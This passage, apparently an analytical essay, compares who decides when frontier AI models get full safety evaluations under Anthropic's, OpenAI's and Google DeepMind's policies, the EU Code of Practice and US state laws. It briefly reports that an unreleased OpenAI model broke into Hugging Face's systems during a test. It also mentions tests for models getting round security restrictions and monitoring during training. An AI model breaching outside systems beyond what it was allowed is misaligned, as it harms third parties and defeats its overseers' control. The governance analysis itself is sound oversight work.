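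The critic was content with a six-month interval for now, but expected it to become uncomfortable as models got closer to being dangerous and progress sped up. A company could then release a new model while relying on an evaluation of an earlier one. Testing the final model before every release would fix this, but the critic conceded that it would also delay releases and tempt companies to rush the tests. Anthropic had given the same reason for abandoning the three-month interval.

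### Whether the officer's discretion could also prevent a test

The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, could order a full evaluation of a model like M4.1. On paper, the RSO had discretion only to be more cautious. Under version 2.2, they could decide that a comprehensive assessment was warranted even if the model met neither condition, but no clause allowed them to cancel one that was due. If a model came out just below a threshold, they could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place.

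The RSO could also make judgement calls on what the policy meant. Where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of the RSO or the chief executive and try to clarify the wording in the next update. To apply the trigger, someone has to decide which areas are risk-relevant, how much weight each test gets and what counts as an accumulated improvement. If two defensible sets of weights show that a model has improved by a factor of 4.4 and 3.6 respectively, an RSO who picks the second puts the model below the trigger. The policy then doesn't require a full evaluation, just as if the RSO had waived it.

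So the discretion could be used in either direction, but an RSO can't interpret a sixfold gain as less than fourfold, or eight months as less than six. The problem did arise with the autonomy tasks in 2024, when Anthropic's staff acted on the reading that let them go ahead and the company disclosed the ambiguity afterwards. The staff believed the replacement tasks were a stronger test, so they were hardly trying to avoid one.

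The policy does not bar the RSO from having another job, so whether the RSO belongs to the safety function depends on who holds the post. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. A senior executive is likely to know a lot about the models, and the RSO's duties include making sure the work has enough resources, which NASA's safety staff could not do. But a founder also has a large stake in the company's success. OpenAI, by contrast, has a committee that advises its leadership.

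### "Significantly more capable"

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. The latest version listed when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December was 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Version | What sets off the rule | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | A fourfold gain in effective compute, and every three months | An evaluation for dangerous abilities |
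| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | A fourfold gain on risk-relevant tests, six months of improvements, or an order from the RSO | A comprehensive assessment |
| 3.4 (2026) | Every three to six months | A published Risk Report |
| 3.4 (2026) | Anthropic determines that a model is "significantly more capable", or that one in internal use poses significantly greater risks | A published analysis of that model |

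Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models that the public can use and some that only staff use, and sets out the dangers, test results, safeguards and reasons for going ahead. Reports do not accompany each release, but between them Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy sets no number for "significantly" and has no equivalent of the six-month condition for an individual model.

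Version 2.2 required a notably more capable model to go through a set of tests that met stated criteria, whereas version 3.4 requires a published analysis of how a significantly more capable model's abilities and behaviour change the earlier conclusions. A Risk Report must still give evaluation results for each model it covers, and Anthropic promises significant effort in investigating the case for risk. But the company now chooses between quick and slow tests, and could in principle base its analysis of M4.1 on an overnight run.

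The baseline for the separate analysis has also changed. In version 3.0, Anthropic compared a new model with those in the most recent Risk Report. In version 3.4, it compares the model with any whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in a system card. Suppose Anthropic covers model A in a Risk Report, then analyses a much stronger model, B, in a system card. A third model, C, is slightly stronger than B. The old wording calls for a discussion of C because C is far ahead of A, but the new wording doesn't, because B has already been analysed. This avoids repetition if the analysis of B was thorough, but if it was thin, Anthropic can rely on that same thin analysis for C.

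Version 3 has some merits, including that it extends to models that only Anthropic's own staff use. When the company determines that one of these could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, though staff may already be using the model by then. Anthropic must also review its decisions to put such models into use in the next Risk Report. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on unreleased models and on the review that comes before internal use. Version 3 also drops the sentence that ruled out further testing for models below the standard.

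Anthropic also gives a reason for the rewrite that has little to do with measurement. It argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for, so it separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Barkett and colleagues would treat a policy change that follows rivals' behaviour as a possible sign of normalization, so a change that anticipates their behaviour deserves some suspicion too.

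However, measurement had become harder, and Anthropic was already relying partly on judgement while the numerical trigger was still in force. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It admitted that ruling the threshold out now took assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the model's sabotage risk, so that its conclusion would not rest on those assessments alone.

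Outside opinion was divided. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on LessWrong, treats the move from version 2.2 to 3.0 as a breach of promises. One view in the discussion was that people should judge such changes on their merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from GovAI, an AI governance research institute, welcomes the added transparency but points out that the company is still largely reporting on itself. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

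The change looks like a loss on the narrower question of who decides on a full evaluation. A rule that applies only when the company decides it does gives much less protection than a trigger set in advance, even if the company publishes its reasons.

### One determination in practice

For example, under version 3.4, Anthropic has reached the threshold for automated research if it determines that its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably involve automation.

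*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents from November. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. A day later, in an amended prospectus for investors, the company said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner notes that both can be true, since the first conclusion is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

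In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the outside evaluator METR had already found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the early-warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Without an agreed number, nobody can show that Anthropic's determination came late.

While it was seeking investors, Anthropic announced that it had crossed one of its own danger thresholds, which is evidence that a company won't always reach the convenient answer. But companies face legal pressure to disclose information in a prospectus, so the announcement is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would decide on a test that only its staff would know about.

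It also left unclear whether a Risk Report on Mythos 5.2 would need outside review if the company as a whole has met the threshold for automated research but the model has not. Version 3.4 requires outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses that threshold. The RSO's duties include making judgement calls on what the policy means.

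### Checks on the two people who decide

The chief executive and the RSO have the final say under both versions 2.2 and 3.4. Neither version has a rule for what happens if the two officials disagree.

Under version 2.2, before releasing a model, the chief executive and the RSO had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The policy gave neither body a veto. Under version 3.4, the two executives share a Risk Report with both bodies promptly after approving it. The board and the Trust must also approve the report in one case, when a major part of the argument for going ahead is that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. Requiring their approval makes sense there, because competition makes that argument tempting. But the two executives need nobody else's approval to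 skip a full evaluation for the usual reason, that the new model isn't much better than the old one.

Internal review has changed slightly. Version 3.0 called for feedback from "separate internal reviewers". Version 3.4 calls for comprehensive internal feedback but doesn't require the reviewers to be separate from the people who drafted the report. However, at least 200 employees must receive the full text, and any of them could object.

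The channels for reporting a breach have become stronger. In 2023 Anthropic only planned to have a reporting policy by the time its models reached the next level of risk. Version 2.2 let staff report anonymously to the RSO, and complaints about the RSO could go to the board. Under version 3.4 staff can choose who receives a report, including an executive who does not work under the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate.

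These channels work best when an employee can point to a clear rule that was broken. Under version 2.2, an employee could report that seven months had passed without a comprehensive assessment. Under version 3.4, an employee who thinks a new model needed one cannot cite a missed date and would have to argue that the chief executive and the RSO misjudged how capable the model was.

About once a year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Both versions exclude the substance of the decisions from this review. Under version 2.2, a reviewer could ask for the date and result of each preliminary assessment and compare them with the fourfold and six-month conditions. Under version 3.4, the reviewer can check that a Risk Report came out on time and that the right people approved it, but has no standard for disputing the company's determination that a model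 wasn't significantly more capable.

Outside review of the Risk Reports does cover their substance. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a version with very little removed. Since April 2026 the Trust has had the power to approve the choice of reviewers and to request a review. In the 2024 LessWrong discussion, an Anthropic employee doubted that any outside organisation could yet carry out a proper audit, and a METR employee replied that companies' reluctance to share access was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity. Two years later METR examined a private version of the August report along with extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's published review, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

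This account relies on the policy texts, except for the lapses and the few published decisions. The texts are good evidence of who may decide and what would count as a breach, but they don't record how often the RSO has ordered an assessment that the numerical thresholds did not require, or how many preliminary assessments came out just under fourfold. Anthropic may well test more than its policy requires. Outsiders know about the three-day delay in 2024 because version 1.0 set a deadline and Anthropic chose to disclose that it had missed it.

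## OpenAI's written rules: an advisory committee that can ask for more testing

OpenAI relies on a committee, whereas Anthropic used a numerical threshold. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which took effect in April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads the results of the quick test and may recommend a full evaluation, but no score or date requires it to. The December 2023 beta version of the framework set up both the committee and a dedicated Preparedness team, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI rules.

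Version 2 sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability, which are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, for example by giving a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new route to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development for a Critical one.

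### Which versions count

OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. (A Safeguards Report describes the protections around a model and the evidence that they work.) It gives four examples:

1. every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
2. any agentic system, meaning one that carries out tasks on its own, that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only staff use
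3. any significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as publishing the weights, allowing fine-tuning or adding major features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
4. incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

The first example is hard to dispute, so a flagship model will always get at least the quick test. The other three depend on someone's judgment of what is substantial or significant, and nobody can be sure of an unexpected gain without a test.

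A footnote narrows the fourth example further. If OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes a model it has already placed below the High threshold, the result will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. "Safety measures" probably includes testing as well as safeguards, because OpenAI attached the footnote to its list of what to test.

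The exemption is a sensible default for most such versions. A quantized model is usually a slightly worse copy of its parent that is cheaper to run, and fully evaluating it would waste the time of scarce evaluators. The exemption also doesn't cover descendants of a High or Critical model. But it has no fixed baseline, so unlike Anthropic's version 2 rule, it could let a series of small gains through without a full evaluation.

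The exception for risks that OpenAI has already dealt with becomes more important over time. Once the company has safeguards for models that reach High in biology, another such model may add no new risk, and the main question is whether it could reach Critical. That makes sense if the old safeguards suit the new model, which is a matter of judgement.

The rules could be read either way for M4.1, the invented biology update. It is a fine-tuned version of a model below the threshold, so the product lead could cite the footnote. A safety staff member could answer that the laboratory manuals are a reason to expect a significant gain, or that the search tool is a major new feature. In doubtful cases, the SAG makes the final decision.

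### From the automated tests to a deep dive

Every covered model goes through automated tests, called scalable evaluations, before deployment. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are the scores at which a model may have reached a dangerous level. Testers are supposed to use the most capable settings and the best available tools. This rule would settle one of the arguments over M4.1, because the 73% it scored with its search tool would count rather than the 68% it scored without it.

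The results go into a Capabilities Report, together with anything noteworthy that affects how to interpret them. The SAG reads the report and chooses what to do next. It has three main options:

- It can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards.
- It can find that the model has not crossed one and, if the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, recommend no further action.
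- It can recommend a "deep dive", or full evaluation, if it needs more evidence. This may involve expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or anything else the SAG requests.

A score above an indicative threshold doesn't by itself trigger a deep dive, because OpenAI treats the scores as one input to a "holistic judgment". Even for models that may be close to Critical, "the SAG retains discretion over when to request deep dive evaluations".

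The SAG can use its discretion to be cautious. If M4.1 scores 73%, the SAG can skip the deep dive, treat the model as High and go straight to safeguards. That may well be better than waiting months for a human study too small to detect a moderate effect. A company that did this after every alarm would have little need for full evaluations of the models that triggered them.

Models with clean results are the harder case. In the worked example, the product team and the company disagreed only about these models, and the framework makes it easy for the SAG to stop without asking for more testing on them. Deep dives are also supposed to confirm that the automated tests work. But if OpenAI runs them only on models with high scores, it will find false alarms but not the dangers that the tests missed. To find those, it would have to run some deep dives on models with low scores. The "periodic deeper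 dives" that OpenAI mentions in the introduction could do this, but OpenAI doesn't say how often they would happen.

OpenAI says it has two grades of test because of the pace of releases. It explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed tests that could keep up. Experts would continue to do deep dives to make sure that the automated tests were "measuring the right things". The pace of releases is a good reason to run a quick test on everything. It is also a reason to put the deep dives on a schedule, because an undetected fault in the automated tests can do more damage when more releases depend on them alone.

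The rules set a similar condition for using outside evaluators. If OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". OpenAI may decide that four weeks of testing isn't feasible 16 days before a launch.

### Who can overrule the committee

The framework has no clause barring SAG members from also being responsible for a launch, so they may have release dates of their own to meet. In the framework, OpenAI describes the SAG as a "cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders", which could include the head of a product, but in the announcement it wrote of "internal safety leaders".

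OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. So the chair, whose position depends on the chief executive, could alone settle a dispute over whether the framework covers M4.1.

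| Decision | Who makes it under version 2 | What constrains them |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: does the framework apply? | The SAG, if the case is doubtful | The "plausible chance" standard and the four examples |
| Sufficiency: is the quick test enough? | The SAG recommends and leadership has the last word | No score or interval that forces a deep dive |
| Duration: how long may a deep dive take? | No specific person or body, so presumably leadership | No minimum |
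| Release: does the version go out? | Leadership | Advice from the SAG, and a board that may reverse the decision |

Leadership can also act without the SAG, and OpenAI states explicitly that the SAG cannot "filibuster". OpenAI seems worried that an undecided committee could hold up a decision by staying silent. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since a committee that could stall a release could also stall an emergency withdrawal. But a full evaluation also causes delay. If the SAG wants four weeks to evaluate M4.1 and the chief executive has promised it to customers in two, the chief executive can decide without waiting for the SAG.

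The SAG may usually have more power than this suggests. If a busy chief executive approves whatever it recommends, the SAG has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. The clause matters when a recommendation threatens something the chief executive cares about, such as a launch date.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and can review decisions and demand information. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee had made inquiries or asked for more data before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit mission, published the testimony and called it limited evidence that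 the nonprofit was trying to do its job. A critic has little reason to exaggerate in OpenAI's favour, so the delays are probably some evidence of real oversight. Asking for more data is also close to ordering more tests, although the committee can do so only for models it has been told about.

### Who has to raise a doubtful case

OpenAI makes the SAG responsible for deciding whether the framework covers doubtful cases, but doesn't require anyone to bring those cases to it. The SAG and the head of the safety organisation oversee how the company carries out the framework, so either could look for versions that should have been tested. Any employee can raise a concern about a possible violation or about how the framework is working, and can ask for a summary of test results and SAG recommendations. These rights are useful, but an employee has to suspect a problem before using them, and a product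 lead who believes M4.1 is just a feature would see no reason to refer it to the SAG.

The people who run the tests may have done much of this work. OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the job involved running capability evaluations and working across research, policy and product teams. Someone in that position would probably hear about M4.1 before launch. But OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and moved the work into other groups, according to a Financial Times report that the blogger Goryachev (2026) relays in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*. The move could have helped evaluators spot new versions early by bringing them closer to the teams that build the models. It could also have left nobody with the job of looking for new versions, since the framework never assigned that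 job to anyone by name.

A simple fix would be for the product team to send the SAG a list of every version it plans to deploy, including those it considers exempt. The SAG would then decide about coverage for every version, not only for those that someone else found doubtful.

### Does the framework guarantee anything?

The most detailed published criticism of version 2 is *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025). The paper applies affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible or easy for people to do, to each clause of the text. A clause may allow, encourage, request or demand an action, and a demand is a requirement that nobody can work around.

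By this standard, they find that OpenAI requests some evaluations but does not demand any. They compare the framework with a list of 24 AI risk categories and find that OpenAI prioritizes evaluating only three. They also argue that the chief executive controls whether evaluations happen, who does them, and with what resources. The framework does not guarantee evaluators the time or independence they need.

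Part of this argument is too broad. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but that is true of every voluntary policy, including the version of Anthropic's with a numerical trigger. If a demand must be impossible to evade, no company can make one by publishing a document. They miss the difference between a promise that OpenAI could break and one that it never made. OpenAI promised that every covered model would take the automated tests, so skipping them would be a breach, but it made no such promise about deep dives.

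They also read the filibuster clause as permission to bypass evaluations. The clause only covers decisions made without the SAG, and it doesn't exempt anyone from the automated tests. Their reading fits deep dives better, because those depend on a recommendation that leadership can reject or choose not to wait for.

They also write that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the board's safety committee. This looks out of date, because it relies on a 2024 announcement and Kolter now chairs the committee. Their broader worry, that one person's judgement carries too much weight, doesn't depend on that claim.

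OpenAI's best defence is probably in the framework itself, which the company presents as one part of a larger set of safety measures. That would explain why the framework leaves out many of the 24 risks, and OpenAI does test for several of them elsewhere. The company also promises to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for each major deployment, so a reader of a system card can see whether a flagship model had a deep dive. Readers may not be able to tell this for a minor update, since the promise covers only major deployments.

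### A number or a committee

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment after a set gain in test results or six months of improvements, whereas OpenAI's SAG may decide whether to ask for a deep dive whatever the score. A committee works better for a model like M4.1, whose jump in biology could disappear in an average, and it can take account of odd results that a formula doesn't cover. A fixed trigger protects better against the pressure of a launch date, because no one has to speak up in the week when doing so is hardest. It also gives employees a missed date or figure to point to, while an employee at OpenAI could say only that the SAG should have been more worried. A company could combine the two by setting a fixed trigger as a minimum and letting a committee go beyond it. Anthropic had roughly this arrangement until February 2026, with its Responsible Scaling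 Officer in place of the committee.

### The rewrite of 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company thought the framework, which dated mostly from December 2023, no longer suited its models. During a test, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

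OpenAI then ran additional evaluations and concluded that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, calls the model the first to receive that designation. This roughly follows the written procedure, in which early signs lead to more tests and then to a finding. OpenAI had also accepted some delay by pausing about two weeks of the training that prepares models for release. But everyone at the company was watching Astra and the early signs were alarming, so the episode is weak evidence of what happens to an obscure update with a reassuring score.

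In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it still linked to the April 2025 version when it announced that Astra had reached that level. Going by news coverage up to early December, OpenAI has not yet published the new version, and it is unclear whether that version will include a fixed trigger for full evaluations.

OpenAI has adopted something like a fixed trigger for monitoring. Constantin reports that the company now requires automated monitoring during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which adds about 20% to the computing cost. Someone must still judge whether a model is as capable as Sol, but nobody then has to argue that a particular training run looks dangerous enough to monitor. OpenAI could write a similar rule for deep dives. Its other statements leave more to judgement.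 In eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, says that requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see".

A post from late September suggests that OpenAI's rules for training may become firmer. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about the risks, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. Even a team with no evidence of danger would then have to argue that it was safe to continue. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it is working on a framework to codify it. The framework would add to a growing set of documents, which has included OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*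 since May 2026.

### Reviews between stages

OpenAI described its current practice on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. As the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model now passes through three stages: research in isolated systems, use by staff in their ordinary work, and release to outsiders. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

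Before staff can use a model outside the isolated systems, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting round security restrictions. Others replay records of past coding work to see how the new model tends to behave. OpenAI treats the move out of isolation as a large increase in risk because the model can then reach the internet and the company's source code and internal messages. Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and reviews the alerts that monitoring produced during internal use. The most capable models also go to outside testers.

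These reviews have an advantage over the "plausible chance" standard because a model's move from one stage to the next is visible, so a review can take place without anyone first suspecting a dangerous gain in capability. M4.1 would need a review if OpenAI treated it as a new model starting in research. If the product team only connected a search tool to a model that customers already use, the model would stay in the same stage, and its review might depend on the older rules about significant changes.

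A review is also not necessarily a full evaluation. Under Version 2, outside testing depended on whether OpenAI thought a deployment warranted it. The November account sounds firmer because it includes a promise of outside tests for the most capable models, but without a definition of "most capable", OpenAI can still decide which models those are.

日本時事新聞 reports that the SAG "may" check the decisions at each stage and that the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, but it does not identify the reviewers. If they are safety staff with no stake in the launch, OpenAI has closed much of the gap in version 2. If the product team reviews its own model and the SAG checks only when it chooses, the team can still decide that the quick test was enough.

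The November arrangements do give the SAG one firmer power, over the disclosure of incidents. Any employee can propose that OpenAI make an incident public, and if staff disagree, the SAG decides.

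## Other developers' rules and the law: triggers the product team does not set

Google DeepMind also started with fixed intervals. In version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold gain in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) dates that text to 17 May 2024 and marks it as defunct. The current version has no such numbers, so none of the three companies now has a numerical trigger for testing a particular model. Legislators in Europe and three American states have since written rules that take some of these choices away from the companies.

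### Google DeepMind's two conditions

Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind carries out a "critical capability assessment", the deeper of its two grades of test, before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. The only exception is for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

A later version of the same model needs another assessment only if it meets two conditions:

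1. It has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.
2. Google DeepMind believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for thinking the model's risks acceptable.

The second condition makes sense for a model that already has strong safeguards against misuse in biology, because a little more skill in biology may not change the case for releasing it. But it also lets a much more capable version skip the assessment if the company believes its earlier reasons for release still hold.

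To check the first condition, staff compare the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so that small gains across several versions are counted together. They do this after each post-training run, using measures such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. They "may" also run a light version of the danger tests. M4.1, the hypothetical biology update, would get the comparison because the product team fine-tuned it. But its general scores might hardly change, and the jump in biology would show up only if someone chose to run the light biology test. If the team had only connected M4 to a search tool, there would have been no post-training run to trigger a check.

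The company also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to be reached before a model becomes dangerous. When a model reaches one, staff assess how close it is to the real danger level. If they decide it is still far off, they may move the alert threshold. That can be right when a test has become too easy, but NASA's engineers came to accept eroded seals in the same way. An outsider would need to see the analysis to tell whether the test was too easy or staff had come to accept a warning sign.

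The framework gives some decisions to "the appropriate governance function". Its three-sentence section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but names no officer or committee, so a reader can't tell from it whether the head of a product takes part. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement overall, but calls this section thin and objects that the company still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Google may well have a clear procedure that it hasn't published.

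### The European code

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act is vague about what this means in practice. A voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail, and a company can sign it to meet its legal duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on dangerous models. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission planned to start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026.

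A company that signs the Code must carry out a full risk assessment at three points:

1. before it puts a model on the European market
2. whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially weakened
3. at least every six months for its most capable models, with an updated report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies

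The Code's examples of the second kind include further training, access to more tools, serious incidents and the arrival of better test methods. If the company changes a model on purpose, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

M4.1 has had further training and has a new tool, so it matches the Code's examples better than it fits any of the company rules. The Code also tells testers to give a model the tools its users are likely to have, so the 73% score with the search tool counts. It suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, but the product team promised M4.1 to customers in three weeks, or 15 business days. The company would have to move the date or explain to the AI Office why less time was enough.

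Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points it chooses, for example every month or each time the computation used in training doubles. It has to describe and justify these points in its safety framework, which the AI Office receives without redactions. This roughly follows the recommendation in Aghion and Tirole's footnote, because the company commits itself before anyone has a launch to defend. If a light test gives a worrying result, the company is supposed to test more broadly or deeply, or start a full assessment.

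### Models that count as "similarly safe"

The Code's main exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model, called the safe reference model, must normally have been through the full assessment, although a model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can also qualify. The new model has to pass three tests:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question.
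- It scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities. The company may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

The company makes this judgement separately for each risk. It could find M4.1 similarly safe to M4 for hacking, but it could hardly do so for biology, where M4.1's score rose from 61% to 68% even without the search tool.

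A similarly safe model still needs an assessment before release, but the company can reuse the parts of the old one that remain appropriate. The company also doesn't need independent outside evaluators for any risk on which the model qualifies as similarly safe, and if the model qualifies on every risk, it needs no six-monthly report. A good result on a quick test can therefore let the company skip the most independent part of the full evaluation for the same kind of version that the team and the company disagreed about in the worked example.

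Small gains could also add up. Suppose a company treats a two-point rise on a biology test as minor, and each new version serves as the reference for the next. After five versions the score has risen ten points, and no outside evaluator has tested any of the five. The definition of a reference model doesn't rule this out. The Code does call for a wide safety margin. The AI Office also gets a justification each time, so an official who kept the old reports could add up the gains.

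The company makes the judgement, but the Code describes a division of responsibility within the company that it will presume to be adequate. The head of research or product manages the risks of the models they build. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors this work and is responsible for conducting risk assessments, and that executive "must not also be responsible" for research or product development. Of the rules so far, this one most clearly separates the safety function from the release date. However, a company can propose a different arrangement, and the Code doesn't say whose view prevails if the two executives disagree about whether a model is similarly safe.

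### OpenAI's version of the European rules

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company meets the European Code and California's law. When it published the document on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The new document therefore states the legal minimum, and its wording is looser than the Code's in several places.

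| Subject | The Code | OpenAI's published framework |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter tests | The company will run them at trigger points it has set | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them, for instance when it releases an updated model |
| Six-monthly report | Due unless the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools are unchanged, or another exception applies | OpenAI decides every six months whether one is needed, and skips it if abilities have not "materially" changed, or another exception applies |
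| Outside evaluators | Required unless the model is similarly safe or the company can't find qualified ones | OpenAI "may solicit" input from outside experts |
| Who oversees risk | A board committee, with a separate executive to monitor risk, is one accepted arrangement | The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, with further detail left to the Preparedness Framework |

For Europe, this document is only the public summary of a longer framework. The AI Office may have seen firmer promises in that framework, but the public can't hold OpenAI to them without seeing them too.

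The six-month rule probably makes little difference to OpenAI's flagship models, because the company has been releasing a new one every seven to twelve weeks and each needs an assessment anyway. The rule matters more when a company keeps a model on sale for a long time while gradually adding tools to it.

OpenAI also says that pre-release tests may be the wrong way to deal with harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, and that monitoring after release may work better. That view is defensible, but manipulation is one of the four risks that every company must assess under the Code. The question of who orders a full evaluation hardly arises for this risk, because OpenAI is still working out how to assess it.

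The law has made one clear difference to which risks OpenAI covers. The Preparedness Framework addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's new framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, the figures in California's law.

### American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after the governor signed the final amendments in March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. The three texts share most of their wording (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

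They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and the count includes any later fine-tuning. The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, they must also publish a report that includes summaries of the risk assessments they carried out under their framework.

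The three laws require a company to describe how it approaches certain subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and reviews assessments before a release, but they do not require any particular test. Suppose a company wrote that it runs automated tests on every new model and that the head of product decides whether anything more is needed. This would be a poor rule, but the company would comply with the law by describing it and following it.

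The duty to comply does give a written trigger legal force. In 2024, Anthropic finished its evaluations three days late, and the only consequence was an embarrassing disclosure. If a company put a three-month limit in its California framework today, missing it would breach state law. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep firm numbers out of the framework, and OpenAI and Anthropic both deal with their legal duties in documents separate from their main safety policies. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, including in those main policies, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. But it is often harder to prove that a company broke a promise when the promise was vague.

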